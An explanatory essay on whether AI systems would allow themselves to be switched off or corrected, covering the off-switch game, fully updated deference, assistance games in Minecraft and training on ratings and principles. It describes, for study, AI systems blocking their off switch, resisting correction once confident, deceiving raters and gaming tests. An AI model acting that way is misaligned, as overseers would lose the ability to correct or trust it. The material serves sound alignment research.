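*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when an AI would let a person switch it off. Suppose the mother is in hospital for a week and the AI could move her bedroom downstairs. It estimates a 60% chance that she would be relieved, worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would feel she had lost her home, worth −20.

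| What the AI does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the bedroom without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the move and lets her allow it or switch the AI off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because she will allow the move only if it is good for her. Compared with switching itself off, the AI gains the 6 that comes from the good case. Compared with going ahead, it avoids the loss of 8 that comes from the bad case. Its incentive to leave the off switch alone is the smaller of these two numbers:

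$$\Delta = \min\{\,0.6 \times 10,\;\; 0.4 \times 20\,\} = \min\{6, 8\} = 6$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI's incentive to let a rational person switch it off is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the AI thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. The AI has to treat her decision as evidence about what she wants. If it believed the off switch was triggered at random, it would have no reason to leave her in control of it.

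### How mistakes weaken the incentive

People don't always decide correctly. If the mother makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, asking is worth $6 - 14e$, so it remains the best option until she is wrong about 43% of the time. But the AI tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that she would like the move, it will ask only if she is wrong less than 18% of the time. At 99%, the limit is 2%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes, in a more general setting, that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI will preserve its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

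An AI is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone. Nobody would want the child to be able to switch the car off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can always do better than one that follows orders literally. They also studied how the robot's performance suffers when its model of the person is wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

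Miscommunication can matter as much as human error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an AI assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner. It estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first raises it to 40.5. If the assistant mishears her answer more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by not asking. Any drawback to asking also reduces this advantage, and a loss of half a point would cancel it.

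Neth adds that an AI might not want to learn. The result that it would want to assumes that it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But perfect updating is too hard to compute in general, and an AI can rationally refuse free information if it suspects it might misread the evidence or if it gives extra weight to the worst case.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors can also remove the AI's incentive to let itself be switched off. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games. Suppose a programmer accidentally leaves out the possibility that the mother would hate to lose her upstairs bedroom. The AI then considers only values above zero, so it would see any attempt to stop it as her mistake. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*,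 rightly point out that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, but an off switch is supposed to protect against such mistakes.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the AI's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more options.

### What happens when the AI has learned enough?

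Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the objection that an AI that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned what it needs to know. Suppose the AI thinks the mother cares most about safety, independence or company, but doesn't know which. It starts by prioritizing safety, and the daughter reaches for the off switch, so the AI concludes that safety was wrong. A compromise between the other two would score 5 whichever is right. The family knows which is right and could score 7 without the AI, so the AI should let the daughter switch it off.

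But it can also block the switch, keep watching until it knows whether the answer is independence or company, and then achieve 10. Since 10 is more than 7, it resists, and an AI that foresees this will resist from the start.

If the mother really does want independence or company, the AI's resistance is good for her. But she may want something that isn't on the AI's list, such as for everyone to leave her alone. The AI would still settle on the best of its wrong answers and defend it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more extreme example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to keep people around only until someone tells it what that colour is.

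An AI has a reason to let people take over only if it believes that what they do reflects what is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. Making it believe that it can't learn any more this way would therefore remove its reason to defer. If it were still uncertain about what is right, it would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the objection depends on a badly chosen list of possible values. An AI could start by giving some weight to every computable set of values, as the universal prior does with explanations. The true values would then be on the list, and a well-informed AI would resist only when people would be better off if it did. But several sets of values can fit everything a person does, so the AI might not settle on the right one even if it is on the list.

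Russell defended the approach in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. Yudkowsky's side had complained that a rule for learning values only moves the difficulty up a level. Russell answered that this is how computer science makes progress. People can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their heads, but they can write down a method for finding it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky had already accepted that such a rule might be short, but he denied that it helps with the off switch. He argued that an AI with a wrong rule will pursue whatever the rule leads it to and won't let anyone stop it. Russell maintained, for the reasons given in the original paper, that the AI would let people switch it off.

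Yudkowsky seems right about the theory. Uncertainty protects people while the AI knows it lacks information, but not from a bad rule for interpreting that information. Uncertainty could still be useful for a long time in practice, because an AI in a real home would keep facing questions it couldn't answer. Engineers could also let the AI learn as much as possible before giving it any power, examine what it has learned, and leave it with some uncertainty when they deploy it. One hope is that the science of human behaviour will improve quickly enough to give each generation of AI a good enough rule.

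### Assistance games in Minecraft

Astral Codex Ten also complained that nobody knew how to give a modern neural network uncertainty about its goal. Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, have since done this for a building game based on *Minecraft*. A person builds a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks from a plan that only they can see. The AI works alongside them and has to guess the plan. Both players gain a point for every correct block and lose one for every wrong block. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20.

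A standard training method failed because the AI lost points for its first guesses, which were mostly wrong, and learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated guessing from acting. One part of their network predicts the plan and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program adapted from AlphaZero uses both predictions to choose the AI's moves.

The researchers also needed a simulated person to train the AI with. Simulated people who played almost perfectly built much faster than real people and predicted real people's moves badly. The best results came from combining planning with imitation of five real people, recorded in 18 building sessions.

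| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real people needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

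The experiment shows that a neural network can act sensibly on an uncertain goal, and accept a correction because of what it reveals about that goal. But it tests only part of the theory. During training, the program could score the AI's guesses against the correct plan for every house, and no such plan exists for human values. The AI also had no way to stop the person from correcting it, so the experiment didn't test whether it would leave an off switch alone. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the AI with an assistant trained on human ratings, because that method is hard to apply to the game.

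### Human ratings and written principles

The ratings that companies use to train chatbots are mostly comparisons between two answers. A program learns a score $r$ for each answer by assuming noisy rationality, which for two options gives

$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. This method doesn't require a theory of what a value is, and it has produced useful assistants. But the score pools the raters' preferences and may not match those of any one person or group. Suppose half the raters come from a culture in which 90% prefer care at home, and half from one in which 20% do. Overall, 55% prefer care at home, which gives it a lead of only 0.2 in the score. The chatbot would treat the options as nearly equal, although most people in both groups have a clear preference.

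Laidlaw and colleagues list other faults. Raters can be fooled, so training can reward deception. They also usually judge one reply at a time, which discourages a chatbot from asking a question now to give a better answer later. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing ratings with an assistance game in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the chatbot has completed it. The judge would know the task, so fooling the user wouldn't earn a reward.

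Developers can also write down principles and have a language model judge answers by them. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022, and OpenAI's training on fifteen described traits is a more recent example. People can read the principles, argue about them and change them. The principles can also require conduct that raters might not think to reward, such as accepting correction. But instructions to keep old people safe and respect their wishes don't settle what to do about the mother's stairs. The model that applies the principles has to decide, and an AI in training can learn to exploit that model's mistakes just as it can exploit a person's. Ahmed and colleagues worry that as models replace human raters, people may lose ways to contest the values that AI systems act on.

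| Requirement | Assistance games | Human ratings | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | One person's, in the basic game | The raters' | The writers' |
| Telling aims from errors | Needs an accurate model of how people choose | Treats raters' consistent errors as aims | Can name some errors |
| New situations | Depends on which goals the AI considers possible | Depends on how the scores generalise | Can give reasons, which a model must interpret |
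| Hard search | Exploits errors in the model of the person | Exploits raters' errors | Exploits the judging model's errors |
| Not changing people | No gain in theory, since $\theta$ is fixed | Can reward manipulation | Can forbid it |
| Staying correctable | While the AI is uncertain | No built-in reason | Can demand it, without guaranteeing it |

Developers can combine these methods. For example, they could give an AI a written principle that it should ask before doing anything irreversible, even when it is confident. That would help when an assistance game no longer gives the AI a reason to ask. However, all three methods are weak against an AI that searches hard for high-scoring plans, and a combination would be too if every method in it overrated the same kinds of plan.

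The entry about changing people also needs a qualification. In the basic game, the AI gains nothing by giving a person new tastes, but only because the game treats what she wants as fixed from the start. Like Hibbard's later proposal, it therefore has trouble with people who change their minds for good reasons.

### Would a roughly right value learner correct itself?

None of these methods will give a perfect result on the first attempt. Paul Christiano has argued that this may not matter. An AI that is roughly right about what its overseer wants will know that she wants it to understand her better, so it will help her improve it. Any AI that starts close enough to what she wants would then move closer, like a ball rolling into a valley. Researchers call the set of good enough starting points a *basin of attraction*. Christiano made the claim about AI systems that accept correction, and others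 have extended it to value learners in general.

The argument is plausible for mistakes that the AI can recognise. Suppose its picture of the mother contains 100 mistakes, and it can recognise 90 of them if it looks carefully. If each review removes 30% of the recognisable mistakes that remain, only two or three of them are left after ten reviews. The other ten mistakes all remain, because the AI's rule for interpreting her counts them as correct. Arbital's objection applies to these, since an AI has the same reason to resist changes to its rule for learning values as to resist changes to the values themselves.

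Engineers might find the remaining mistakes by testing, but Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that they would find enough. He compares the engineers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they can see, but the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and to build one they have to understand what waves and salt will do to it. An AI meets the equivalent of that storm when it has worked on many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Engineers understand much less about how training affects such an AI than shipbuilders understand about steel. If they train away each fault they notice, they may only teach the AI to pass their tests.

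Gillen concludes that this way of building a correctable AI is almost certain to fail. His comparison is a good reason to distrust a clean test record, but his estimate is less convincing. He reached it by imagining designs that would pass every test and fail later, and he admits that this is hard to do without bias. He also agrees that better tests and better tools for examining networks would improve the odds somewhat.

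The overseer can be wrong too. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that people may be mistaken about their own values, refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs, or choose advisers who agree with them. If an AI defers to such people, the AI and its overseers together need to improve, and Christiano's argument covers only the AI's side. One reader replied that an AI could look for mistakes in its reasoning much as people do, using its best current idea of what a mistake is. He expected this to correct some kinds of error reliably and others hardly at all.

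Another reader considered what might happen over several generations if an AI helps to shape the society in which children grow up, and those children later correct the AI. Each step might seem reasonable to the people alive at the time, but the last one might horrify us. He suggested distrusting the judgement of future people who could no longer survive as hunter-gatherers. That test would rule out people who spend their lives stimulating their brains' pleasure centres, but it would pass a healthy and capable society that had learned from its AI never to question the AI.
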